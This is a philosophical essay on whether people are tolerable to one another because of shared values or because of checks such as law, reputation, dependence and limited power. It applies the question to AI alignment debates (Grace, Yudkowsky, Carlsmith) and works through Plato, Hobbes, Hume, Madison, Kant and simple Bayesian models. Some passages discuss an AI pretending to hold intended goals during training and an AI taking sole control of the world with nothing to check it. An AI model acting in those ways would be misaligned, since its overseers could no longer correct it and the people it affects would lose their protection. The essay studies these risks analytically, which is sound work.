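# Whether people are tolerable to one another because of their values or because of the checks on them

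## The argument from the variety of human values, and the objection to it

People disagree about what matters, yet most of them can live alongside most of the others. This may be partly because human values have enough in common, and partly because law, reputation, the need for other people's help and lack of power stop most people from doing much harm, whatever they value. How much is due to shared values and how much to these checks is an old question about human nature and politics. It is now also a question about artificial intelligence, because some writers on AI argue that if people can differ this much and still be tolerable to one another, an AI whose values differed modestly from ours might be tolerable too.

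A man can be a good neighbour even if he holds a religion you do not share, gives no weight to the suffering of animals, and would put a small gain for his own family ahead of a large loss to strangers. He keeps the noise down, returns what he borrows, and does no more than grumble when his party loses an election. Many people who are content to live next door to him would hesitate to accept him as sole ruler of the future, with nobody able to overrule him now or later, although his values are the same in both cases.

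### Why a small error in an AI's values might matter

Here, an AI's values are the criteria it uses to choose among plans. In the podcast episode *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the word this way, for criteria that need not match the text the model produces. Developers try to set these criteria by training a system on many examples and rewarding or correcting its output, in the hope that it ends up with the aims they intended. Much of the older literature describes the result as a *utility function*, a rule that scores every possible outcome, and describes the AI as choosing whatever scores highest.

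Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that such a function would have to be both detailed and accurate. In *Complexity of value*, he argues that an AI that had to do right without consulting humans any further would need preferences containing a large amount of information, which no short formula could capture. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argues that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system with a detailed and reliable inheritance from human morality.

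Yudkowsky imagines removing one human value at a time. A mind that had nearly all human values but lacked boredom, the dislike of repetition, could replay one excellent experience until the end of time. A mind that valued the feelings of discovering something, finding love and helping a friend, but did not care whether any of it had happened, would be satisfied with the feelings alone. A mind that valued everything except subjective experience might go on making real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky is unsure whether such a mind is possible. "A single blow and all value shatters," he writes, though he grants that not every blow would do this.

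He is glad to imagine a future of strange beings whose pleasures he could not understand, but he worries that a mind without one of these concerns would have no reason to notice the lack. He argues that human boredom is a particular product of evolution, and that most possible maximisers would explore only as far as was efficient and then repeat the best thing they had found.

### Grace's argument

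Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, doubts that such examples show as much as people think. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists gaps in the standard argument that superhuman AI would destroy humanity or leave its future without value. She does not conclude that AI is safe. In the Hear This Idea interview *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI and Whether the X-Risk Case Holds Up*, she recalled putting the chance of the world's destruction at about 19 per cent and thought she might have raised her estimate since. One gap is the step from the claim that an AI's goals will differ from ours to the claim that they will be disastrous. The premises and conclusion of her reasoning are as follows.

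1. Different humans would probably still have somewhat different values after any amount of reflection.
2. Human values therefore fill an extended region in the space of possible values, and not a single point.
3. If an AI's values fell inside that region, the result would be no worse in expectation (that is, averaging over the possible outcomes by their likelihood) than a long-run future that the values of other humans determined.
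4. So some divergence between an AI's values and one's own is probably fine, in the sense of being no worse than what one should have expected without AI.

The first premise can also apply to a single person. Grace suggests that one person might reach different values depending on accidents in how they reflected, and that a slightly misaligned AI could then have the values of some version of that person. The rival hypothesis is that people would converge if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), calls that hypothesis strong, convenient and so far undefended.

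The third premise may not hold for someone who both believes that her own values would produce a vastly better future than anybody else's and expected a small fraction of the future to go her way. She would lose a great deal if an AI took the whole future, even if its values were as human as her neighbour's. Grace finds neither condition obvious, and says that anyone who thinks both are true has more general problems than AI to worry about.

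If the argument works, a pessimist has to show that an AI's values will be too far from human values, not just that developers will fail to copy them exactly. Grace says nobody knows how close is close enough. She writes *d* for the distance between the human-like goals that training aims for and the goals the AI acquires, and she names two things that could make *d* large. First, a finite number of examples leaves some misfit between the function developers want and the one the system learns. Second, training might produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended goals, in which case its actual goals could be almost anything. If developers avoid the second outcome, she thinks *d* is plausibly very small.

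She replies to the boredom example that deleting boredom reduces one component of human value to zero, and trained systems do not usually err in that way. She compares values with faces. A child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose, and the result hardly looks like a face. Image generators trained on many examples almost never leave out the nose, although nobody could have written down what a face looks like. Carlsmith accepts that Yudkowsky's cases are rather specific sorts of difference, but adds that Yudkowsky sometimes extends the claim to slight changes in many directions. On that version, even a subtly altered definition of happiness would lose most of its worth once a powerful AI pursued it to the limit.

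Grace describes a larger region around that of human values, containing every set of values that incentives in the environment can bring reliably enough into line with typical human values. She observes that human society relies heavily on such incentives, and that most of the time particularly evil people "don't do anything too objectionable because it isn't in their interests". She expects the region to be smaller for more capable creatures such as advanced AIs, but not to disappear, and she sees it as a further reason to think that an AI's values could be somewhat off without disaster.

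### The everyday premise

Grace concludes that an AI in charge would be no worse than other humans in charge. This is a comfort only to someone who thinks other humans in charge would be acceptable. She does not argue for that at length in her text, and it may seem to need no argument, because ordinary experience appears to support it. One of the hosts of Hear This Idea said to her that lots of people "have pretty different values, but they all seem roughly fine".

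Other writers appeal to the same experience. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, expects that AIs will largely share human social and moral concepts because developers will train them on human data. He would be happy to grant even unaligned AIs some control of the future, just as he would grant it to human children who do not share his exact values. A reader replying to Carlsmith's essay argues that if every additional powerful being with different values made a person's own position worse, ordinary births would too, and people ought to prefer an Earth of 800 million to one of 8 billion because each person would have more relative power. The reader doubts that anyone should prefer this, and thinks an argument for the danger of AI that applies equally to population growth probably contains a mistake.

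Both comparisons assume a good deal of social structure. Barnett would place the AIs inside the legal system and give them some but not all control. The children in his comparison will also grow up under laws and among many other people. The reader who argues from population growth makes an exception for AIs that are warlike, stand outside human culture or form a natural coalition against humans.

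### The objection from checks

People know one another's values almost entirely from conditions in which anyone who did serious harm would suffer for it. The police might arrest them, their friends might drop them, or their customers might go elsewhere. Even if none of that happened, they would be one against many. Decent conduct in those conditions is good evidence that human values lie within Grace's larger region, the one that incentives can manage. It doesn't directly show whether a future shaped by the same values alone would be acceptable. So when someone readily grants that an AI would be safe if its values fell within the human region, their confidence may come from long familiarity with what incentives achieve.

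Grace's remark about particularly evil people shows how the borrowing could happen. Such people are human, so their values fall inside the region of human values unless one draws it to exclude them. Yet by her account, they are bearable because they do not benefit from causing trouble. In the Hear This Idea interview, one of the hosts restated a similar thought of Grace's about power, that some humans do try to take over the world and tend to fail. They fail because there are few of them and very many people who do not want the world taken over, not because they are less clever than everyone else.

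The objection is that the neighbour's record does not show what kind of ruler he would be. He might be kind and careful or he might be dreadful, and his record is consistent with both. The objection does not assume that people are wicked underneath.

It also shows that Grace's third premise is ambiguous. A future determined by "the values of other humans" could be one in which billions of people bargain, compete and restrain each other, or one in which a single person's values settle everything. An AI that had taken control of the world would resemble the single person. Even an AI with perfectly human values might do worse than the first future, because people there check one another and nothing would check the AI. The second future is a fair comparison, but everyday life offers much less reason to be comfortable with it.

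Carlsmith reaches the same conclusion by starting from the fear of AI rather than from the thought that people are fine. He asks why the arguments for mistrusting an AI's values would not also apply to human beings. He is taking up a complaint by the economist Robin Hanson that writers on AI risk seek too much control over the values that steer the future. Various friends of Carlsmith's endorse two value systems that Yudkowsky treats as ruinous: endless repetition of the best experience, and bliss without contact with reality. If they would still hold such views on reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standard they are in effect paperclip maximisers, like the AI in the stock example that turns all available matter into paperclips. Selfishness raises the same difficulty without any exotic philosophy. A thorough egoist called Bob wants good things for Bob, another called Sally wants them for Sally,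 and many people who are not egoists still favour their own families and communities.

Carlsmith thinks that if a test implies most humans are paperclip maximisers relative to one another, the test is at fault. The test is how much one would like the universe after some agent had become superintelligent, made its motives consistent, taken sole command and rearranged everything to suit itself. Almost nobody looks trustworthy under those conditions. Before AI, people never shared a single set of goals, and their social order did not rest on one. Their coexistence, he writes, involves "a heavy dose of not having to find out" what others would do as superintelligent dictators. He adds that this is intentional, and points to checks and balances and countless other incentives and hard limits on power. On this view, making AI safe looks less like a problem of getting values right and more like a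 problem of the balance of power. In his next essay, Carlsmith describes a momentum in thinking about AI risk towards concluding that more and more agents, including humans, can't be trusted to optimise the universe hard.

He thinks shared ethical norms, as well as checks, make people tolerable to one another. He also thinks a great many humans, if they came to rule, would do far better than a paperclip maximizer, both in sparing other people's lives and in making the future good to live in. He does not offer the balance of power as reassurance, because AI might upset the existing balances. A new balance among powerful agents who were all indifferent to human welfare would probably leave humans badly treated, so somebody who cares about the right things has to hold enough power to protect them.

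### Terms

A *check* is anything outside a person's own concerns that deters or prevents them from harming others: law, reputation, mutual dependence or limited power. A person's *values* are what they care about for its own sake, as distinct from what is to their advantage. If a neighbour returns a ladder only because he will want to borrow a drill from its owner next month, he is acting from self-interest and may not value honesty.

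A person has *checked tolerability* if others can live acceptably with him while the usual checks hold. He has *unchecked tolerability* if others could live acceptably with the results if he acted on the same values with no checks. Limited power is itself a check, so removing every check also means giving him power. Years of friendly exchange across a fence show that a neighbour is tolerable in the checked sense, but whether he would be tolerable as sole ruler depends on the unchecked sense. "Acceptably" is a modest standard in both definitions, since a person could live with a future that falls well short of the one she would have chosen.

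The *acceptable region* is the set of value systems whose unchecked pursuit by a powerful agent would still give an acceptable future. The *incentive-governed region*, which is Grace's larger region, is the set of value systems whose holders behave acceptably as long as incentives make it worth their while. The acceptable region lies more or less inside the incentive-governed one, because an agent that would treat others well without incentives will usually do so with them. Daily life supports the claim that most human value systems lie in the incentive-governed region. But the conclusion that an AI with roughly human values would give an acceptable future requires most of them to lie in the acceptable region. That does not follow, because ordinary conduct would look much the same if many of them were in the incentive-governed region but outside the acceptable one.

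Good values and effective checks both produce decent conduct, so the conduct alone does not show which was at work. Statisticians call this problem confounding.

Some values come from checks. An *internalised norm* is a rule that a person still follows after other people have stopped enforcing it. A child whose parents punished lying may grow into an adult who tells the truth even when no one could find out. If she cares about honesty for its own sake, it is one of her values, even if punishment first taught it to her. The definition leaves open whether that value would last if the checks disappeared for good.

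## Four kinds of check, and the thought experiments that remove them

Law, reputation, mutual dependence and limited power restrain people in different ways, and someone can escape one of them while still being restrained by the others. They are easy to lump together as "society" because they usually act at the same time. Philosophers have been imagining people without checks for more than two thousand years, but their best-known thought experiments remove fewer of these checks than readers tend to remember.

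### What each check needs in order to work

*Law* is a check on someone when a stronger authority will punish him for breaking a rule. The authority has to find out what happened, work out who did it and be able to reach him. A statute that nobody enforces is not a check in this sense, though people may obey it because they think it right.

*Reputation* is a check when people will treat someone worse later because of what they believe he has done. It needs no authority, but it needs witnesses who talk and future dealings in which their opinion affects him. It also matters whose opinion it is. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), calls honour "a great check upon mankind" but says it largely fails when men act in a body, because a party man can count on his own side's approval for anything that helps the party and soon learns to despise the other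 side's complaints. Among such colleagues, his reputation may even depend on how much he harms outsiders.

*Mutual dependence* is a check when a person needs something that others can withhold, or that he would destroy by harming them. People need a great deal from one another because, as Hume writes in *Of the Origin of Justice and Property*, nature gave human beings numberless wants and slender means of meeting them. Dependence can restrain a person even if nobody would discover the harm he did. A man who secretly poisons the only doctor in the valley loses his own medical care, whether or not anyone suspects him. But need restrains a person only if he can't take what he needs by force. A slave owner may rely on his slaves for every meal, but his need doesn't protect them as long as he can force them to work.

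*Limited power* is a check when a person cannot do the harm, or would probably fail because others can resist. A victim's ability to hit back also belongs here, since it deters only an attacker who is too weak to ignore it. The other three checks partly depend on this one, because a person with enough power could defy the courts, silence his critics and seize whatever he needed.

A hermit in a national forest has no reputation to lose, but a ranger can still arrest him for starting a fire. Two smugglers can't sue each other, but each needs the other because one has the boat and the other has the buyers. An absolute king may be above every court and still need an army that obeys him. Hume, in *On Government*, doubted that authority could ever become "quite entire and uncontroulable" under any constitution. In Hume's Britain the king held the executive power, but using it was immensely expensive,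 and only the House of Commons could grant the money. Hume thought the House could have taken away the crown's powers one by one by attaching a condition to every grant.

Dependence can also protect people who would lose a fight. Hume remarks in *Of Justice* (1751) that men, when united, have enough bodily force in every country to keep women in subjection, but that women can commonly break up this alliance by their "insinuation, address, and charms". On this account, the men wanted something from women that they could not get by force alone.

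### The ring of Gyges

In Book II of Plato's *Republic*, a young man called Glaucon asks Socrates to show that justice is worth having for its own sake. To make this as hard as possible, he argues for a view he says he does not hold. According to that view, the best thing in life is to do wrong and go unpunished, and the worst is to suffer wrong without being able to retaliate. People who cannot get the best make laws and agreements to protect themselves from the worst. Any real man strong enough to resist such an agreement would be mad to accept it.

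Glaucon supports the view with a story. Gyges, a shepherd who serves the king of Lydia, takes a gold ring from a corpse and finds that it makes him invisible when he turns its setting towards his palm, and visible again when he turns it back. He becomes a messenger to the court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom. Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one worn by a just man and one by an unjust man. He predicts that both men would steal from the market, enter any house they liked and kill anyone they pleased, so nobody could tell them apart by their actions.

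Gyges's ring removes detection. A court cannot sentence an unknown offender, and neighbours cannot shun him, so law and reputation both fail. But Gyges still needs other people: he has to become one of the shepherds' messengers, and he needs the queen's help to kill the king. The ring also doesn't make him strong. Although Glaucon says its wearer would be "like a God among men", a locked door would still stop him, and traders would eventually stop coming to a market he robbed every day.

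Escaping detection is also different from escaping punishment. *The Ring of Gyges*, a reading guide from Lander University, asks students to imagine an act that nobody would discover and that would bring no punishment even if somebody did. People often have one of these freedoms without the other. Soldiers who loot an occupied town in daylight may face no punishment even though everyone can see them. An employee who steals office supplies may go unnoticed at first but still risks being caught and punished when someone counts the stock.

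Glaucon calls the imagined result "a great proof" that people are just only because they have to be. But it is a prediction, based on his assumption that all men believe injustice benefits them more than justice does. Testing it would take evidence of what people do when they are anonymous. His brother Adeimantus, who argues the same case, allows exceptions for people whom some divinity has inspired with a hatred of injustice and for people who have attained knowledge of the truth. He thinks everyone else condemns injustice only because cowardice, old age or some other weakness keeps them from committing it.

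Glaucon's other thought experiment is less famous but makes a better test. He imagines a perfectly just man who has a reputation as a villain until he dies. If the man seemed just, Glaucon says, people would honour and reward him, and nobody would know whether he was just "for the sake of justice or for the sake of honours and rewards". While the ring removes outside reasons for behaving well, the false reputation adds strong ones for behaving badly, since Glaucon expects such a man to be whipped, racked, blinded and finally impaled. Anyone who stays just through that must care about justice. Giving in shows much less about a man, because torture can make people abandon things they do value.

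Socrates's reply takes up most of the dialogue. In Book IX of the *Republic*, he compares the soul to a many-headed beast, a lion and a man, joined together inside a human shape. He argues that wrongdoing feeds the beast and starves the man, so going undetected is no advantage. The wrongdoer who escapes notice "only gets worse", whereas punishment may tame the brutal part of him. In Book X, Socrates concludes that a man should do what is just whether or not he has the ring of Gyges, and even if he also has the helmet of Hades, which in Greek myth made its wearer invisible too.

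This answers a different question from the one Glaucon's prediction raises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic*, Socrates takes the basic challenge to be how justice affects the just person's own success or happiness. Even if he is right about that, most people who found the ring might still use it and make themselves miserable. Plato does not seem to have been optimistic about them. Socrates says that it is best for everyone to be ruled by a divine wisdom within themselves, and that an external authority should rule those for whom this is impossible. A person ruled by their own reason would be tolerable without checks, but Socrates doesn't estimate how many such people there are.

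### Hobbes's state of nature

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes removes the check of law from everybody at once. In chapter 13 he asks how people would live without a common power over them, that is, a sovereign able to make and enforce rules. He answers that they would be in a war of every man against every man. He argues that nothing in this war can be unjust, because injustice requires law and law requires a common power, and that force and fraud become the chief virtues.

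Hobbes keeps limited power as a check, and his argument depends on it. Some people are stronger or quicker than others, but the differences are too small to make anyone safe from the rest. The weakest man can kill the strongest, Hobbes says, by secret plotting or by joining with others who are in the same danger. He finds people even more equal in mind than in strength. Some dependence also remains, because a man who needs allies has some reason to keep them, and so perhaps some reason to be known as a person who keeps his word.

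Rough equality limits what any one person can do to the rest, but it makes nobody safe. Hobbes says that no man, "how strong or wise soever he be", can count on living out his natural span, and that people without a power great enough to protect them will rely on their own strength as a caution against everyone else. Out of caution, even a man who would gladly leave his neighbour in peace may strike first if he cannot tell whether the neighbour would do the same for him.

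Hume describes a similar case from the point of view of a good man who falls among ruffians, far from any law or government. He arms himself with whatever sword or shield he can seize, no matter who owns it, and thinks only of survival. His conduct has changed a great deal, but his values need not have. People's violence without law, or peacefulness under it, is therefore weak evidence about their values.

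For the same reason, Hobbes's war is a poor guide to how the decent neighbour would behave as sole ruler. People in the state of nature are dangerous partly because they fear one another. A ruler nobody could overthrow would have no such fear, so he might treat others better than a frightened equal would, but he might also treat them far worse, because nobody could stop him.

Hume doubted that the state of nature had ever existed for long enough to deserve the name, because people are born into families and their parents train them to follow some rule of conduct. He considered the state of nature a philosophers' fiction, similar to the poets' golden age but less pleasant.

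Others used the fiction to explain why the strong accept restraint. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), one of the essays defending the proposed Constitution of the United States, Madison writes that even the stronger individuals in a state of nature are uncertain of their condition, so they submit to a government that may protect the weak as well as themselves. This is compatible with Glaucon's remark that no real man would submit if he were able to resist. Madison's strong men submit because they are not strong enough to be sure of winning, and neither account gives a man who is sure of winning a reason to submit.

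### Creatures too weak to resist

In *Of Justice*, the third section of *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume writes mostly about the rules of property. He argues that people have these rules because they are useful, and he tests this by changing the circumstances. If nature supplied everyone with everything they wanted, nobody would bother to divide it up. People would also not need property if each of them cared about others as much as about himself. After a shipwreck, people seize whatever will keep them alive, and Hume asks whether anyone would call that a crime. He concludes that people need justice in the ordinary condition between these extremes, where most goods take work to get and people favour themselves and their friends but can learn the advantages of fairness.

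He then imagines a species of rational creatures living among humans, so much weaker in body and mind that they can never resist us or make us feel the effects of their resentment. He thinks the laws of humanity would bind us to give these creatures "gentle usage", but justice would not restrain us at all. They would hold their possessions only by our permission and would have to give up at once whatever we wanted. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls the paragraph controversial and connects it with Hume's view that justice requires a rough equality of power.

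The case removes dependence, at least in the form that could protect the creatures. Human beings might well want their labour, but they could command it, and the creatures could not refuse. The case also removes any limit on human power over them. But human beings would still check one another. A master who starved his creature might lose his neighbours' respect, or break a law that other humans had passed. Hume passes over this when he says that our compassion and kindness would be "the only check" on our will. He also uses "check" more broadly than the definition here allows, because compassion is one of the things the master himself cares about, and so is a value.

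With that adjustment, Hume is more hopeful than Glaucon's spokesmen for injustice, who expect nothing good from anyone who can do as he likes. Hume thinks that a person with complete power over others would still owe them gentle treatment, and that compassion might move him to give it. But in the next paragraph he admits that Europeans who imagined themselves so far above the peoples they conquered abandoned humanity as well as justice.

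Even if compassion held, gentle treatment is less than most people have now. A creature with a kind master might be well fed and fond of him, but he could still take its house if he wanted it. Some people would find such a future acceptable and others would not, so two readers who agreed about how kind human beings are could disagree about whether most human values lie in the acceptable region.

Hume has another case that removes only dependence. He supposes that every human being could survive and reproduce without help, and that nobody had dealings with anybody else. Nobody in this world is weaker than the rest. Hume concludes that each person would put himself before every other being, on every occasion and to the utmost of his power. But this conclusion depends heavily on his stipulation that each of them loves "himself alone". If they had the compassion that he allows the masters of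 the weak creatures, they might often behave quite differently. Thought experiments of this kind, including Glaucon's ring, can show where a given set of values would lead once a check has gone, but not which values people have.

### Designing for knaves

Hobbes's remedy for war is a power strong enough to keep everyone in order, but somebody then has to keep that power in order. Madison writes that one must first enable the government to control the governed and then "oblige it to controul itself".

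Hume reports an established maxim among political writers that anyone who designs a constitution should assume every man is a knave who pursues only his private interest, and should arrange things so that this interest leads him to serve the public. Otherwise, the writers say, liberty has no security except the good will of the rulers, which is no security at all. According to the National Constitution Center's introduction to Hume's essay, Alexander Hamilton was borrowing from Hume when he repeated the maxim in America.

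Hume accepts the maxim but also says that it is "false in fact". He admits that this looks strange, and explains it partly by the way honour fails inside a party. He also points out that an assembly does what its majority wants. If 51 members out of 100 follow their private interest, the assembly will act as if all its members were knaves, however public-spirited the other 49 are. Hume adds that self-interest will always influence the majority. But he thought that people were generally more honest in private than in public life, so on his view the members of a senate are more honest than its record suggests.

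Something similar applies to an office with a single holder. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 people in every 100 would abuse a certain power if nothing stopped them. If ten people drawn at random hold it one after another, the chance that at least one abuses it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. A single abuse might be enough to end free elections. The designer of the office cannot tell in advance who would abuse the power, so he has good reason to plan for a knave, even though 95 people in 100 would not abuse it. People lock their front doors for much the same reason, without assuming that most people are thieves.

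Even Hume's explanation of the British constitution depends partly on honest men. He says the Commons could have taken every power in the state but did not, because the crown had many offices to give away and individual members wanted those more than a stronger House. Yet he says the crown can rely on this influence when it has the help of "the honest and disinterested part of the house". If every member had been a knave, the crown might not have had enough offices to control the House.

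Madison's version is the best known. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he writes, by tying each official's personal interest to the rights of his office, so that he defends those rights against other officials. Madison admits that the need for such devices may be a reflection on human nature. But his remark that men would need no government if they were angels doesn't imply that they are knaves, since there are many degrees of virtue between the two. He describes the policy as using rival interests to make up for "the defect of better motives".

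Madison also considers trusting somebody's values instead. A hereditary ruler who did not depend on the society might protect a minority from an unjust majority. Madison calls this a precarious security, because such a ruler might just as well side with the majority or turn against both. The ruler might be good, but the outcome would depend entirely on his character, and his subjects could do little about it. Madison preferred a large republic with so many interests and religious sects that a majority could seldom unite for an unjust purpose.

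Madison, however, did not want every official to be under every check. He approved of permanent tenure for judges because it would soon destroy "all sense of dependence" on whoever had appointed them. A judge who needed to please a president would be under a check, but it would protect the president and not the people who came before the court. Dependence gives a person a reason to treat those he depends on well, but they may want him to harm somebody else.

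Immanuel Kant gave the most extreme version of the argument for design in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), where he held that even a nation of devils could establish a state if they had understanding. Each devil sees that he needs general laws to survive, but would secretly like to exempt himself from them. A good constitution sets their selfish inclinations against one another so that they behave in public as if they did not have them. Surprenant, in *Kant on the Virtues of a Free Society*, takes this to mean that a good citizen need not be a good person.

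Kant's argument does not depend on how bad people are. If a constitution would work for devils, it should also work for human beings, whatever they are like. So vetoes, courts and elections are not evidence that the people who set them up were knaves or thought their neighbours were. The success of such a constitution also does not show that its citizens are good, since devils under the same laws would act in public as decent people do.

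### Conscience

A man buys eggs at an unattended roadside stall, with nobody in sight, and puts the full price in the tin. No check appears to be at work. He may pay because he values honesty, but there are other explanations.

He may believe that somebody is watching. In the *Republic*, Adeimantus complains that parents and poets recommend justice for its rewards, including rewards from the gods, and threaten the wicked with punishment in the next world. Clever young men then begin to wonder whether the gods exist, whether they care, and whether sacrifices might bribe them. Once they decide they have nothing to fear from the gods, they see no further reason to be just. The expectation of punishment had restrained them, so it was a check, and it worked whether or not the gods were real. If the man at the stall pays because he fears a god or a hidden camera, his payment is no better evidence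 of honesty than it would be if the farmer were standing beside him.

He may pay because he would feel guilty otherwise. Guilt hurts, so it can look like a punishment he gives himself. Suppose he could take a pill that would prevent the guilt. If he would take it and keep the money, he was avoiding a feeling and cared little about the farmer. If he would refuse it because the farmer would still be out of pocket, he cares about the farmer, and his guilt comes from caring. Many people would probably find it hard to say which they would do.

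Or he may pay out of habit, perhaps because his parents once made him take a stolen sweet back to the shop. Socrates describes this sort of training with approval in the *Republic*. He says adults refuse to let children go free until they have set up in the children's hearts "a guardian and ruler" like their own. What began as other people's authority then restrains the child even when those people are absent.

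A check is by definition outside a person's own concerns, so guilt and honest habits are not checks. A rough way to sort the cases is to ask what would still influence the man if he became sole ruler. Police, customers and gossip would no longer restrain him. His sympathy for farmers would remain, as would his dislike of feeling guilty and his habit of paying, at least at first. A fear of divine punishment would also remain, since he could not overthrow a god, but only for as long as he believed in that punishment.

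An internalised norm of honesty would also go with him, if he cared about it for its own sake. His dislike of guilt protects everyone else less dependably, because a ruler has plenty of flatterers to tell him he has nothing to feel guilty about. The habit is hardest to judge, since we can't tell from one purchase of eggs whether it would last thirty years with nobody to correct him. Glaucon may have had something like this in mind when he insisted that his just man must live with a reputation for injustice until he dies.

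## How much restrained conduct reveals about values

We learn little about a man's values from one purchase of eggs, but people usually judge a neighbour on years of conduct, such as returned ladders and quiet evenings. That record is probably some evidence of his values. How strong the evidence is depends on how differently people with good and bad values behave under the same checks, which we can quantify with a small model.

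### Five people and a bicycle

Suppose a thief can sell a stolen bicycle for half of what its owner will pay to replace it. Taking it gains him 1 and costs the owner 2. Let w be the weight he gives to other people's losses, where 0 means he ignores them and 1 means they matter to him as much as his own. Let F be the penalty he expects, which is its size multiplied by its probability, so an 11 per cent chance of a penalty of 10 gives F = 1.1. F stands for all the checks together, including fines, lost friends and a beating from the owner. (A lock he might fail to break reduces his expected gain instead of adding a penalty, but it affects his decision in much the same way.) He takes the bicycle if 1 − 2w − F is above zero.

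The table works this out for five people under strong checks, weaker checks and none.

| Weight on others' losses | F = 1.1 | F = 0.5 | F = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | −0.1, refrains | 0.5, takes | 1.0, takes |
| w = 0.1 | −0.3, refrains | 0.3, takes | 0.8, takes |
| w = 0.3 | −0.7, refrains | −0.1, refrains | 0.4, takes |
| w = 0.6 | −1.3, refrains | −0.7, refrains | −0.2, refrains |
| w = 0.9 | −1.9, refrains | −1.3, refrains | −0.8, refrains |

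None of the five people takes the bicycle at F = 1.1, two take it at F = 0.5, and three take it at F = 0, though their values are the same throughout. A visitor who saw only how they behave at F = 1.1 would think all five were honest, and could not tell the person who cares nothing for others from the one who cares about them almost as much as about herself.

Rearranging the condition shows that a person refrains when w is at least (1 − F)/2. Someone who leaves the bicycle alone with no checks must have a w of at least 0.5, but at F = 0.5 the same restraint shows only that w is at least 0.25. At F = 1.1 it shows only that w is at least −0.05, which rules out only people who enjoy other people's losses. That is still worth knowing, because people who would accept a loss to hurt one another would behave badly even under heavy policing. Misconduct, by contrast, reveals more when checks are stronger.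 A theft at F = 0.5 shows that the thief's w is below 0.25, while a theft at F = 0 shows only that it is below 0.5.

If leaving bicycles alone is what makes these people acceptable, then all five are in the incentive-governed region when F is 1.1, but only two are in the acceptable region. The person with w = 0.3 cares about others, but not enough to go without the bicycle.

Economists have used similar models for some time. *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* (Levitt and List, 2007) assumes that people maximise the sum of their wealth and a moral payoff. In its model, the moral cost of an act grows with the harm it does to others, the strength of the norm against it and how closely other people are watching. The bicycle model puts being watched into F. This placement matters because if part of a person's scruples depends on an audience,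 he will lose that part when the audience leaves.

The same difficulty arises in a weaker form when people choose how much good to do, not just whether to steal. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, by Bénabou and Tirole, models a person's contribution to a good cause as depending on the sum of his concern for the cause, his material reward and his wish to look good. Observers see the contribution and have to guess how much each motive added. Suppose that people vary as much in their appetite for money as in their concern for the cause, and that the two are unrelated. If y is the rate of reward, observers should credit a fraction 1/(1 + y²) of any unexpected generosity to concern for the cause. That is all of it with no reward, half at y = 1 and a tenth at y = 3. Because y is squared, a fine for contributing too little hides motives as much as an equal reward does.

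In this version, the incentive hides motives because observers don't know how much each person cares about money. If everyone cared about it equally, observers could subtract the effect of money and treat the rest as concern for the cause. This would not work for the bicycle, because all five people make the same choice at F = 1.1, which leaves no differences between them to examine.

Engineers face this problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where they try to work out an agent's goals from its behaviour. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) gives the example of an agent that usually, but not always, chooses the better of two actions. The second action is worth 2 more to it than the first, but a rule forbids it to choose the second more than three-quarters of the time, so it chooses the second exactly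 that often. An observer who didn't know about the rule would conclude that the second action was worth only about 1.1 more. One who did know could tell that the difference was at least 1.1, but not whether it was 2 or 10. If the rule were lifted, the agent would choose the second action 88 per cent of the time if the difference was 2, and almost always if it was 10.

They also prove that, under fairly general conditions, an agent under constraints behaves exactly as an unconstrained agent with some other set of goals would. This formalises the confound, since a restrained person can always be redescribed as a free person with milder desires. If the agent could have any goals at all, an observer cannot infer from its behaviour in one setting what it will do under new constraints. Observers can avoid this problem by assuming in advance that the agent's goals belong to some narrower set, and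 for some such sets they can then recover the goals exactly. People make a similar assumption when they take a neighbour to be an ordinary sort of man, and they may well be right, but they did not learn this from watching him.

### From one observation to a hundred

Real checks have gaps. When the police are busy or the shopkeeper goes into the back room, a person who cares nothing for others will sometimes steal. Suppose that, under ordinary checks, people who care about others refrain from stealing on 99 per cent of occasions, and indifferent people on 95 per cent. These rates are invented to allow a calculation.

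Bayes' rule updates the odds someone gives a hypothesis by multiplying them by the probability of an observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the alternative is true. Suppose a woman thinks her neighbour is equally likely to be caring or indifferent, and that the probability of his showing restraint on a given occasion is 0.99 if he is caring and 0.95 if he is indifferent. If she sees him show restraint once, the ratio is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and her confidence that he cares should rise from 50 to about 51 per cent.

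A hundred independent observations of restraint are much stronger evidence. They multiply the odds that the man cares by 0.99/0.95 a hundred times, or about 62 in total, which raises her confidence from 50 to over 98 per cent. An indifferent man would get through a hundred occasions without taking anything less than 1 per cent of the time. A caring man would manage it about 37 per cent of the time, so most caring people would also steal at least once. Since indifferent people take five times as often, one theft divides the odds by five and cancels about 39 occasions of restraint.

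All of this evidence comes from the difference between how often caring people refrain, 99 per cent of the time, and how often indifferent people do, 95 per cent. If the checks were so weak that indifferent people refrained only half of the time, about six observations would provide as much evidence as a hundred do here. If the checks were strong enough to make indifferent people refrain 98.9 per cent of the time, it would take about 4,100. With perfect checks, both groups would refrain equally often, so the ratio would be 1 and no number of observations could distinguish them.

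Decent conduct under checks shows something about people's values, because actual checks are imperfect. But the better the checks work, the longer it takes to learn anything from conduct, so people in a well-policed town may know less about one another's values than people in a badly policed one.

An indifferent man takes things that aren't his mostly when he expects nobody to notice, so his neighbour is unlikely to see him do it. She may see him show restraint a hundred times whether or not he cares about others. The most useful evidence comes from cases in which somebody can record an act but nobody can punish it.

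### When a hundred observations count as one

The figure of 62 also assumes that the observations are *independent*, meaning that once we know whether a man is caring or indifferent, his conduct on one occasion doesn't help us predict his conduct on the next. This is often false. If a cashier works honestly for a hundred days under the same camera, and knows that it never fails, her record amounts to one test of honesty, or perhaps none.

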